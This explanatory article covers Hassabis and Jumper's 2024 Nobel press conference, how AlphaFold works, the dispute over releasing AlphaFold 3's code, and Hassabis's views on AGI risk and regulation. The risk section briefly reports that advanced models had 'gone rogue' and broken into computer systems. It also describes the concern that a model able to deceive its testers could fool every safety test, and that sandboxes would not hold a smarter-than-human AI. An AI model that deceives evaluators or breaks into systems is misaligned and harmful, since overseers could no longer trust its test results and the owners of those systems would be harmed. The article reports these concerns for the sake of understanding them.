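# Demis Hassabis and John Jumper's Nobel Prize press conference in London, 9 October 2024

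## The prize for AlphaFold and the press conference in London

On 9 October 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, held a press conference in London. Hours earlier the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences had awarded them half of that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein. They spoke about proteins and medicine, how much scientific work AI could do, and the harm that more capable AI might cause.

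Hassabis, a child chess prodigy, designed the best-selling computer game *Theme Park* in his teens and later took a doctorate at University College London, where he researched memory and imagination. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and continued to run it. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a holder of 18 world titles at the board game Go, by four games to one. Jumper trained as a physicist and worked on computational biology at D. E. Shaw Research in New York before his doctorate at the University of Chicago. DeepMind then hired him to lead the AlphaFold team (Meyer and Kahn, 2024, *Google DeepMind leaders Hassabis and Jumper win Nobel Prize for Chemistry*).

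Both men have since changed jobs. *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported Jumper's move to Anthropic, a rival AI company, in June 2026. In August, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

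The chemistry prize prompted questions about the future of AI partly because of its timing. The day before, the Academy had given the physics prize to Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield for early work on neural networks, the kind of program that underlies AlphaFold 2 and most current AI. Axios noted in *AI gets its Nobel moment* (2024) that Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

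DeepMind's purpose was another reason. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, the slides for his Nobel lecture that December, Hassabis (2024) wrote that the company began "as a research lab to build AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which press reports also call "human-level" AI. DeepMind took up the protein problem while working towards AGI. The problem suited its methods because the number of possible answers is enormous, success is easy to measure, and decades of laboratory work had produced many examples to learn from.

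### The protein structure problem

A protein is a long chain of amino acids, small molecules that generally come in 20 kinds. An organism's genes determine the order of the amino acids, called the sequence. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the protein's function depends on that shape. For example, an antibody has to fit its target, and an enzyme has to hold the molecules whose reaction it speeds up. People designing a drug to block a protein therefore want to know the protein's shape.

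Biologists can read protein sequences easily and have billions of them, but determining a protein's shape is much harder. The traditional method is to purify the protein, crystallise it and infer its shape from how the crystal scatters X-rays, but many proteins crystallise badly or not at all. Newer electron microscopes use frozen samples instead of crystals, but the work is still slow. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the *Nature* paper that describes the system, that a single structure took months to years and that laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins.

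In principle, a computer should be able to predict a protein's shape without laboratory experiments. The chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in his 1972 Nobel lecture that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which would mean that its sequence determines its shape. However, Hassabis's slides give an estimate of about 10<sup>300</sup> possible shapes for a typical protein, and trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold within milliseconds. This mismatch, known as Levinthal's paradox, implies that something in the physics guides the chain towards its final shape. Simulating that physics atom by atom took too much computing power for even moderately large proteins.

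### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's amino acid sequence, written with one letter for each amino acid. Standard search programs look through databases for related sequences, such as versions of the same protein in other species. One of these databases, assembled partly from genetic material in soil and seawater, holds about 2.2 billion sequences. The programs line up the related sequences under the original, position by position, in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. AlphaFold 2 can also use any structures that laboratories have already measured for related proteins.

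The relatives help because evolution leaves traces of the shape in them. Two amino acids far apart along the chain may touch once it has folded. A mutation that makes one of them bulkier may then spoil the fit unless the other shrinks, so across many species the two tend to change together. Pairs that change together therefore probably touch. According to *Starting at Go*, a review of the field, researchers turned to such statistical clues by around 2010, as it became clear that physics alone would not reach atomic accuracy.

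AlphaFold 2 feeds the alignment into a neural network whose main part, the Evoformer, keeps two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other holds numbers for every pair of amino acids in the protein, representing what the network has inferred so far about their relative positions. The network updates each table from the other in 48 successive blocks, so a correlation among the sequences can improve the estimate for a pair, which then changes how the network weighs the sequences.

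The pair table must also be geometrically consistent. If amino acid A lies close to B, and B lies close to C, then A cannot be far from C, since no side of a triangle is longer than the other two sides together. Jumper and his colleagues arranged the updates in triangles, so that the network revises its entry for A and C using its entries for A and B and for B and C. They did not impose the triangle rule as a fixed constraint.

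A second stage of the network then turns the pair table into a shape. It treats every amino acid as a small rigid body that can move and turn on its own, starts with all of them at the same point, and shifts and rotates them until they form a folded chain. It outputs coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen. The system then sends its result back through the whole network several times to refine it. Some proteins need much more refinement than others. The network found the final shape of LmrP, a bacterial protein, within its first few layers, but it kept rearranging ORF8, a small protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, through nearly its full depth.

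Along with the coordinates, AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score, which estimates how well the distances around it would match those in a measured structure. Jumper and colleagues compared the scores with the actual accuracy on 10,795 protein chains from outside the training data and found a correlation of 0.76. Biologists can therefore see which parts of a prediction to rely on, though those parts are occasionally wrong.

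The network learned all this from measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 170,000 of them. The team then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the predictions with high confidence scores, and trained a new network on these and the measured structures. Once the search for related sequences is done, the final system takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids.

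### The 2020 blind test and the limits of the method

Most of AlphaFold 2's reputation comes from the fourteenth Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, CASP14, held in the summer of 2020. The contest has taken place every two years since 1994. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have only just measured, or are still measuring, so nobody can look up the answers. Entrants have three weeks to return predictions. The targets are also harder than average, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, because the organisers choose them to strain the best available methods.

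An entry's error is the root-mean-square distance between matching atoms when the predicted backbone of the chain is laid over the measured one, leaving out the worst-fitting 5 per cent. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the next best method's was 2.8. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so the runner-up was typically off by two atoms' width and AlphaFold 2 by less than one. With the side chains of the amino acids included, the figures were 1.5 and 3.5. According to Hassabis's slides, predictions become useful to experimenters when the error is under one ångström.

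These numbers come from the team that built the system, but the test was blind and outsiders ran it. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were members of the CASP14 assessment team, wrote in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that they had witnessed "an astonishing breakthrough". The contest covered only 87 protein domains, the more or less self-contained units that make up proteins. On 3,144 newer chains without a close match in the training data, Jumper and colleagues found a median error of 1.46 ångströms. That is somewhat worse, but scoring whole chains is a harder test, because a small error in how two domains are positioned relative to each other misplaces everything beyond it.

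According to Hassabis's slides, the CASP organisers declared the problem solved. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final structure, but the folding problem also includes how the chain reaches that structure, which a correct prediction does not show.

Even for end states, the system's accuracy drops substantially when its search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. Beyond about 100, additional sequences help little. The system also does much worse on chains whose shape depends almost entirely on contact with different proteins in a larger complex, because its input is the one chain without those proteins. It predicts the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, so it can place the atoms around a zinc ion correctly without predicting the ion itself. Its 2024 successor, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins combine with other molecules.

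### The division of the prize

Hassabis and Jumper shared the chemistry prize with David Baker of the University of Washington, who works on the reverse problem of designing proteins that do not exist in nature. In 2003 he made one unlike any known protein. The Academy gave Baker half of the 11 million Swedish kronor "for computational protein design" and split the other half equally between Hassabis and Jumper "for protein structure prediction".

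In its press release, *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences presented structure prediction as the solution to a 50-year-old problem. It credited AlphaFold 2 with predicting the structures of virtually all the 200 million proteins that researchers had identified, and counted more than two million users in 190 countries. It said they had used the system to better understand antibiotic resistance and to create images of enzymes that can break down plastic. The 200 million structures are predictions of varying confidence, and laboratories have measured only a small fraction of them. The number of users is perhaps the better argument for the prize, since it shows that biologists found the predictions useful. The committee waited four years to recognize the work, though Nobel committees often wait decades to see what a discovery leads to.

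According to an opinion column, The Star's *Nobel prizes give Google the glow it craves* (2024), Hassabis had told staff for years that DeepMind should win three to five Nobel Prizes within a decade, and he said at the press conference that he had hoped to win this time. The Academy had neither man's telephone number. It reached Hassabis only minutes before the announcement, through his wife, who had hung up on its Skype calls several times.

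### The record of the press conference

No video or transcript of the London press conference appears to be public, so this account relies on reports by the Press Association, the Guardian, WIRED, Axios, Fortune and The Next Web. The Press Association's report ran in local papers, including the Jersey Evening Post, under the headline *AI in wrong hands could be 'used for harm', warns Sir Demis*. The reports consist mostly of short quotations, usually without the questions that prompted them, so it is often hard to tell whether Hassabis raised a subject himself or was asked about it.

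The quotations do not always match, either. WIRED's *The AI Nobel Prizes Could Change the Focus of Research* (2024) quotes Hassabis as saying of the two AI-linked prizes that "obviously the committee decided to kind of make a statement, I guess". The Axios version begins "It's interesting" and omits "I guess". He may have made the point twice, or someone may have edited the quotation. The Press Association also prints a longer version of his sentence about managing risk than The Next Web's *AI is changing science* (2024). The sense is the same in each case, which is a reason to trust the gist of the reports but put less weight on any single word or hedge.

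Other remarks from that day were made on different occasions. In a written statement in Google DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2024), Hassabis said he hoped that people would look back on AlphaFold as the "first proof point" of what AI can do for science. The Press Association reported that he said at the press conference that it would be seen that way. Jumper compared a year's laboratory work by a doctoral student with a few minutes of AlphaFold in a Sky News interview that Isle of Wight Radio carried. Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), a longer interview published on 21 October, has a photograph of Hassabis in London on the day of the prize, but he gave the interview later, by video link.

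## What Hassabis and Jumper said about AI as a tool for science

At the London press conference, Hassabis and Jumper described AI as a tool that lets scientists work faster. Hassabis added that AI could not yet do the most important part of a scientist's job, which is deciding what to investigate.

### AlphaFold as a "first proof point"

Hassabis said he had spent his career on AI because of the good it could do for billions of people. He suggested that AlphaFold would come to count as the "first proof point" of that, Meyer and Kahn reported. According to The News International's *Trio wins chemistry Nobel for protein design, prediction*, he had long been "dreaming for this kind of impact" and had always felt that AI would probably be one of the most transformative technologies in history. Jumper said that AlphaFold 2's immediate effect was faster research, The Next Web reported. He separately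 told Axios that scientists could now "design better experiments because of the insights provided by AI predictions".

AlphaFold is good evidence that AI can speed up research, since it does in minutes what used to take months or years. It is weaker evidence about science in general, because few problems suit the method so well. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation between Hassabis and Manyika, a senior Google executive, sets out what makes a problem suitable. The conditions are the ones that drew DeepMind to proteins, except that a good simulator can make up for some missing data. Hassabis thought many problems met them.

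Producing the data takes the most effort. "Each data point is years of effort from someone," Jumper said of the Protein Data Bank, the archive AlphaFold was trained on (Scientific American, *AI Comes to the Nobels*, 2024). A field without a similar archive cannot simply repeat what AlphaFold did.

Hassabis also said that AI had become "more engineering-heavy" and now advanced without reference to the brain. The remark is notable because he has a doctorate in neuroscience and his company, DeepMind, set out to combine that subject with machine learning. That day, BBC's *Google DeepMind boss wins Nobel for proteins breakthrough* still described the company that way. AlphaFold 2 supports his claim. It is a neural network, an idea originally taken from the brain, but the parts that made it accurate come from geometry and evolutionary biology.

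### Who asks the question

After two AI-linked prizes in two days, Hassabis said it was "far too premature to talk about AI being involved in all prizes", according to Axios. He said human ingenuity had to come first, in asking the question and developing the hypothesis. AI could do neither, he said, and "just sort of analyses data right now".

The Nobel Prize's *Demis Hassabis* (2024) contains a telephone interview from just after the Academy's call, in which Hassabis made the same point. He called AI systems tools that find patterns in data but cannot work out the right question, hypothesis or conjecture. He limited this claim to the "foreseeable future", and expected the best scientists to do incredible things with such tools, perhaps in smaller teams than before.

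This was a fair description of AlphaFold 2. People chose the problem, measured the structures that the network learned from, and decided what would count as success. A biologist also has to pose a question before the model predicts a structure, although each prediction could be considered a hypothesis that a laboratory can check. DeepMind had promoted the public version of AlphaFold 3 that May as an aid to "novel hypotheses to test in the lab", according to GEN, a biotechnology news magazine.

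AI's results in mathematics have since made the remark look dated. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The model found the proofs, but people had written the problems and knew that each had a solution. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and had already helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. Nobody could have looked up the answers to the open problems, but mathematicians had posed them, and the word "helped" implies that people also took part in solving them.

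Finding a proof requires guessing which intermediate statements might be both true and useful, and each guess is a small hypothesis. This is not data analysis in any ordinary sense, so Hassabis's claim that AI just analyses data no longer holds. The first part of his statement, about who picks the question, has held up better.

In biology, the division of labour between scientists and AI has changed less. Isomorphic Labs, the drug design company that Hassabis founded in 2021 and still runs, introduced its Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE) in February 2026. IsoDDE is still a tool for scientists, though a much better one than AlphaFold 2. In the company's own tests, it was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together in a difficult set of cases that differed from its training examples. It also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, which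 helps chemists choose which candidates are worth making and testing.

The research group Epoch AI has tested this more directly by giving AI models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as planning a research project or designing graphics, which Epoch grades by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In the next round, in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

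Those are roughly the weaknesses one would expect from Hassabis's remark. But the tasks are a small sample of the work at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and they include no laboratory science. Scores are also rising fast. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent in November, 17 points above the best result about three weeks earlier, if the two rounds are comparable. These findings from autumn 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what models will do badly in 2028.

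Hassabis has kept the claim about hypotheses but given up the one about data. In the conversation with Manyika, published in the first half of 2026, he granted that AI could solve very hard problems but said it lacked "true creativity", the ability to come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of prime numbers. "Asking the right question is the hardest part of science," he said. He proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1910 to test whether it would arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said that AI at the time clearly could not do this.

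The Einstein test is a far higher bar than the one he set in London, where he said that AI could not develop hypotheses at all. Most scientists regularly develop hypotheses that come nowhere near general relativity, and a system that failed the Einstein test could still produce plenty of the modest, useful conjectures found in ordinary research papers. Hassabis expected people to supply the conjectures "for the next decade or so", with AI making those people ten or even a hundred times more efficient. He thought that AI might become more of a collaborator after that. A decade looks cautious given how quickly mathematics advanced in the months after he said it.

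### Medicines

Jumper made most of the medical claims at the press conference. He said that the prize represented "the promise of computational biology" and that work with AI would ultimately make people healthy. He expected researchers to soon get better at using their understanding of biology to make medicines, and he hoped this would also allow a quicker response to pandemics.

AlphaFold 2 had by then contributed to research on malaria vaccines, Parkinson's disease, drug-resistant bacteria and treatments for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that affects millions of people in poorer countries. These uses are in research, long before a treatment reaches patients.

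Isomorphic Labs is the most direct test of the claim because it exists to develop drugs using AlphaFold's successors. In July 2025, its president at the time, Colin Murdoch, told Fortune that the company was getting ready to test its AI-designed drugs in people (Nolan, 2025). It was still getting ready when it announced funding on 17 November 2026. In that announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive results from preclinical studies, which come before human trials, in its own cancer and immunology programmes and in work with partners. Hassabis said the money would help in "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials".

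The company wrote that account to accompany a $5 billion investment, so it had good reason to announce a human trial if one had begun, and the lack of an announcement is fairly strong evidence that none had. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) put the total raised over three rounds at $7.7 billion. Two days after the funding news, Isomorphic Labs announced a research collaboration with the drug company MSD, known in the United States as Merck. Investors and drug companies evidently think the approach will work.

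None of this refutes Jumper. A new medicine commonly takes more than ten years to go from early research to approval, and he promised better methods soon, without saying when patients would have the drugs. It does show how much of the work lies beyond structure prediction. At the press conference, Jumper spoke of the "irreducible complexity of biology", and drug development is a good example. After AlphaFold 3 came out, the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe wrote in a blog post quoted by GEN that "drug discovery has not been solved by software". Researchers cannot tell from a better structure which protein to target. Nor does a better structure make a molecule less likely to be toxic, or more likely to survive the stomach, bloodstream and liver.

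IsoDDE covers one more step of drug discovery than AlphaFold 2 did, by estimating binding. Clinical trials test whether a molecule is safe and whether it helps, and most candidate drugs fail in them.

### AlphaFold 3 and its code

Limited access kept many scientists from making full use of AlphaFold 3 at the time of the press conference. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs had described the system in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. Anyone could download AlphaFold 2's code, but for AlphaFold 3 the companies published only pseudocode, an outline of the program that a computer cannot run. Researchers could submit proteins to a public web server, which accepted ten jobs a day at first and later 20, barred commercial use, and offered a fixed list of small molecules. Researchers outside the two companies therefore could not test it on a new drug candidate, although predicting how drugs bind was among the paper's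 main claims, while Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 on its own drug projects.

Structural biologists objected within the hour. Ten of them wrote to *Nature*'s editors, and more than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May, including the Nobel laureates Michael Levitt and Carolyn Bertozzi. In the letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues argued that other scientists could neither check the results nor build on them, and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would waste months of effort. They accepted that a company may profit from its inventions, but objected that this company had received the standing of a peer-reviewed paper for what amounted to an announcement on a company website.

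One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), he asked for the code repeatedly and did not get it. He also told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised version.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal weighs several things, including biosecurity, when it decides about code. That was a weak defence here, because Jumper had reportedly told journalists that the developers had consulted more than 50 specialists and concluded that the system's benefits far outweighed the small additional risk. Commercial interest explains the restrictions better. Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* described the closed server as a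 way to serve researchers while protecting Isomorphic Labs' business.

The protest worked quickly. After the first 500 or so signatures, and before the letter was submitted, members of the AlphaFold 3 team promised to release the model for academic use within six months. Five of those months had passed when Hassabis said at the press conference that the release was "very close". It came on 11 November 2024, about a month later and just inside the deadline.

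AlphaFold 3 was released on narrower terms than AlphaFold 2. Anyone could download the code, but only for non-commercial use. Users had to apply for the parameters, the numbers that the network learned in training, and the code can't make predictions without them. Goddard (2024) reported in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that approval took two or three days. Isomorphic Labs described the release as "for academic use", which is more accurate than "open source", the term some headlines used, because open-source licences normally permit commercial use.

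This resolved the issue for most university biologists. They could run thousands of predictions, use their own molecules and study where the system fails, as outsiders had done to improve on AlphaFold 2. But each generation of these systems has been more powerful than the last and harder for outsiders to obtain. IsoDDE, the most accurate by its maker's account, is proprietary, so AlphaFold 2 may turn out to be unusual in how easily outsiders could obtain it.

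### The effect of the prizes on research

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, feared that the prizes would steer researchers towards AI at the expense of more original work. "Scientists follow the path of least resistance," he told WIRED for *The AI Nobel Prizes Could Change the Focus of Research*. He said academics might choose simulations that AI makes easy over difficult fundamental questions, and computer scientists might confidently enter fields they do not understand. GZERO Media, citing WIRED, noted that the number of papers on a subject tends to rise after work on it wins a Nobel Prize.

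It would be hard to prove Togelius right or wrong by counting papers. AI was spreading through the sciences well before October 2024, and the models have improved enormously since, so many researchers would have started using it even without the Nobel Prizes. The prizes probably made a small difference.

His point about simulation is more interesting, because Hassabis wants much the same thing and considers it progress. Hassabis told Manyika that he had dreamed for more than 20 years of a "virtual cell", a simulation good enough for biologists to run experiments on a computer, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than at the bench. They would explore in the simulation and use the laboratory to check the results. An accurate simulation would save a great deal of time, but if it is wrong in ways that nobody has noticed, biologists will tend to explore only what it gets right, and will have fewer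 chance observations at the bench to correct them. AlphaFold 2 avoided this problem because its developers could test it against thousands of measured protein structures, but there is no comparable set of measurements for a whole cell.

Other critics were more concerned about who does the research. Coulter reported in *Google's Nobel prize winners stir debate over AI research* that the prizes had set off a debate about Google's dominance of the field. The columnist in The Star warned that such honours could distract from the concentration of AI in a handful of companies. Wankowicz and colleagues had already argued that the cost of training large models was pushing universities out of computational research. Hassabis was asked in his telephone interview whether it mattered that a private company had done the prize-winning work. He said he did not think so. The new fields need a lot of computers,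 which are expensive, and companies have the money. In his view, what counts is rigour and fidelity to the scientific method. The signatories of the AlphaFold 3 letter would have agreed and added that the scientific method includes letting other people check the work.

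## What Hassabis said about human-level AI and its risks

Hassabis also spoke about AI's risks at the London press conference. The fullest account, the Press Association's report in the Jersey Evening Post, quotes him as calling AI a "very powerful" and "dual-purpose" technology. He said it had "extraordinary potential to be one of the most beneficial technologies for humanity", but that "bad actors" could also use it to do harm. As the systems became more powerful, he said, people had to "really think very hard" about how to make the good uses possible while limiting the bad ones.

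According to the same report, he said that AI systems at the time were not dangerous, but this might change as they advanced and reached "human level" intelligence. Only "human level" is quoted directly, so "not dangerous" may be the reporter's summary of a more qualified statement. A Guardian profile published that week reported his view that people should take the risks of AI as seriously as the climate crisis. This is compatible with the first statement if he meant the risks of future systems.

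None of the reports contains a date for AGI, a technical route to it or a proposal for regulating it. Hassabis's other remarks that day were just as general. *British Nobel Prize winners on moment they were told they had won* (Carroll, 2024) quotes him telling Sky News that "we just need to be cautiously optimistic", applying AI boldly to good uses and reducing the risks where possible. In a November commentary for Fortune (2024), he and Manyika wrote that "we have to be both bold and responsible". Almost nobody would disagree with that, but it does not help anyone decide what to do when the two conflict. He was more specific in longer interviews before and after the prize.

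### Misuse and loss of control

In August 2024, two months before the press conference, Hassabis said on Google DeepMind's podcast that there were two cases to worry about. One was misuse by individuals or nations. The other was a form of loss of control, in which AI itself might start "going off the rails" as it got closer to AGI. He said the two problems needed different solutions.

The difficulty with misuse is letting good scientists use a system while keeping it from people who would do harm with it. Hassabis considered openness almost always good for science, but made an exception for dual-purpose technology. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a user who abuses it, but it cannot take back the model's parameters once it has published them, because anyone can keep a copy. He called open release a "one-way door". He thought it was fine for the models of 2024 but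 would become dangerous in two to four years, or once AI systems could act more independently. He suggested that companies openly release only models about a year behind the best ones.

He had fewer answers to the risk of losing control of AI. He said that ordinary computer security and sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments for running a program, would be enough for the next few generations of AI but would not contain an AGI smarter than people. He hoped that better ideas would come in time, perhaps including AI systems that monitor their successors. He most wanted to test for the ability to deceive, because a model that can deceive its testers could also fool them on every other test.

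The quotations from the London press conference deal only with misuse. The paraphrase about human-level AI could refer to misuse or loss of control, since a more capable system is both more useful to criminals and harder to control. Hassabis had linked loss of control to the approach of AGI on the podcast, so he probably had that risk in mind in London too. On the podcast, he placed himself between well-known people who saw no risk and those, like Hinton, who saw a lot.

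Hassabis's reported remark that current systems were safe and future ones might not be was similar to his company's formal position. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote for Google DeepMind that May that advances in AI might eventually bring "new risks beyond those posed by present-day models".

### Harmful proteins and viruses

The misuse closest to the prize-winning work is biological. Carroll reported that some people feared such technology could help someone create bioweapons or enhance viruses. AlphaFold 2 is a fairly indirect way to do either, because it does not propose new sequences. Design tools like Baker's would be more useful to someone who wanted a new toxin.

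In March 2024, seven months before the prize, Baker and other protein designers published voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in their field. More than 90 scientists signed at first. They wrote that the benefits of current AI tools for protein design far outweighed the potential for harm. They promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

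The promise about DNA is the most practical of these, because a protein designed on a computer is only a string of letters. To make it, a laboratory normally orders DNA that encodes it and puts the DNA into cells, which produce the protein. A supplier that checks its orders can stop a dangerous design, whichever software produced it.

But the people who signed were never the ones likely to misuse the technology, and the commitments do not bind anyone else. They carry no penalties and do not restrict the release of the design software. Signatories promised to use careful suppliers, but careless ones can stay in business. Screening works largely by comparing an order with known dangerous sequences, so it may miss a new protein that does the same damage with a different sequence, and AI is good at finding such proteins. The signatories did promise to support better screening.

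By 2026 Hassabis was more worried about general-purpose models, which a pledge among protein designers does not cover, than about protein software. In July he told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could pose grave biological and nuclear threats that no government could control (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

### His forecasts for AGI

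Hassabis told the podcast in August 2024 that DeepMind had begun in 2010 as a 20-year project and was on track, and that he would not be surprised if AGI came within the next decade. Twelve days after the prize, he told Axios that AI might be "overhyped in the near term" but was "still massively underrated in the long term". His view of the timing helps explain why he was relaxed about the systems of 2024 but anxious about their successors.

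In spring 2025, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, according to Perrigo's TIME profile, *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame* (2025). He gave the same range that December, Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) reported, so his latest date was then about 2035. In May 2026, he said 2030, plus or minus a year, in a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published. His latest date had moved about four years earlier in five months, while his earliest had barely changed. The new estimate also matches the 20-year plan of 2010. In August, when he gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind, he said AGI was "close at hand", according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026).

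He has said less about the technical route. On the podcast he talked about combining AlphaGo, which plans its moves, with Gemini, Google's family of language models, to make agents that carry out tasks on their own. In December 2025 he said that companies would at least have to keep scaling up language models. He guessed that they would also need one or two more breakthroughs as important as AlphaGo or the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, an interview from May 2026, attributes his shorter forecast to a growing belief that the industry had found the right technical path, with agents as his main example.

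Hassabis's dates are for a demanding definition of AGI. Perrigo reported that Hassabis might apply his general relativity test, whereas OpenAI defined AGI as technology that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In early 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI before the end of Donald Trump's second term, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it could come as early as 2026. Different definitions explain some of the gap between their forecasts and Hassabis's.

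Hassabis's bar for human-level AI is so high that a system can do serious damage long before reaching it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that by the beginning of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that advanced models had gone rogue and broken into computer systems. Hassabis still considered AGI a few years away at the time. "Not dangerous" may have been a fair description of the models of October 2024, but it was wrong to expect the danger to begin at human-level intelligence.

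### From light regulation to a slowdown

In August 2024 Hassabis wanted governments to start by updating their existing rules in fields such as health and transport for AI, and to learn to test the most advanced models. He said new rules might make sense in "a couple years time", because the technology was changing so quickly that a law written five years earlier would have regulated something completely different. He published his own plan for regulation 23 months later.

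Over that time, he seems to have grown more worried about competition between companies and countries. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said that racing made AI harder to keep safe and that rules would work only if most countries agreed to them, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. In January 2026, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported.

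At Stanford, he described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Every lab would be better off if they all took more time over safety, but a lab that slows down alone falls behind. Each therefore has a reason to hurry whatever the others do, and the result is a "race to the bottom". Google DeepMind is also in this race. Nolan reported that its restructuring in August 2026 followed delays to its models and several prominent departures.

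Hassabis would have preferred to avoid the race. On the podcast he called for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many countries run together, to handle the last few years of work on AGI. He told the Stanford audience that with a magic wand he would have built AGI in such a place, where the best researchers could criticise each other's work and try to understand each step before taking the next. He said AGI might have come ten years later, but specialised systems like AlphaFold could have gone on curing diseases in the meantime. In his view, the commercial success of chatbots made this approach impossible.

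AlphaFold is good support for this argument. If narrow systems can deliver much of AGI's medical benefit, fewer people would die because of a delay in building it, which weakens a common argument for hurrying. Hassabis had said something close to this in October 2024, when he told Axios that "we don't have to wait" for AGI because existing AI could already revolutionise drug discovery. The point is less certain because AI-designed medicines have moved slowly towards human trials.

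Hassabis published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. It proposed a standards body for the most advanced models, starting in the United States. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. At first, labs would voluntarily submit new models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt. If the risks became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

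This is far more than he asked for in 2024, and the last provision directly addresses the prisoner's dilemma, because no lab has to slow down alone. But the tests come shortly before release, and a lab may use a powerful model internally for months before that, including to build the next one. Amodei later proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. The body would also have limited power over a foreign company that published its model's parameters online, since Americans could download them whether or not the model had passed the tests.

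On 12 September Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. Hassabis replied on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). On 30 November he endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact under which humans must always control AI. VandeHei and Allen reported both statements in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) and found that little had followed from the first. The labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but at the start of December there were no new laws or real enforcement. By Hassabis's reasoning, a voluntary accord will not hold for long, because a lab that breaks it gains an advantage.

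### Google's pledge on weapons

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis insisted on a contract clause barring military use of DeepMind's technology. Perrigo reported that the clause had quietly disappeared over several corporate restructurings, and that Google was selling AI systems developed under Hassabis to armed forces, including Israel's. Google also publicly pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed that pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. Hassabis and Manyika announced the new principles and wrote that democracies should lead AI development.

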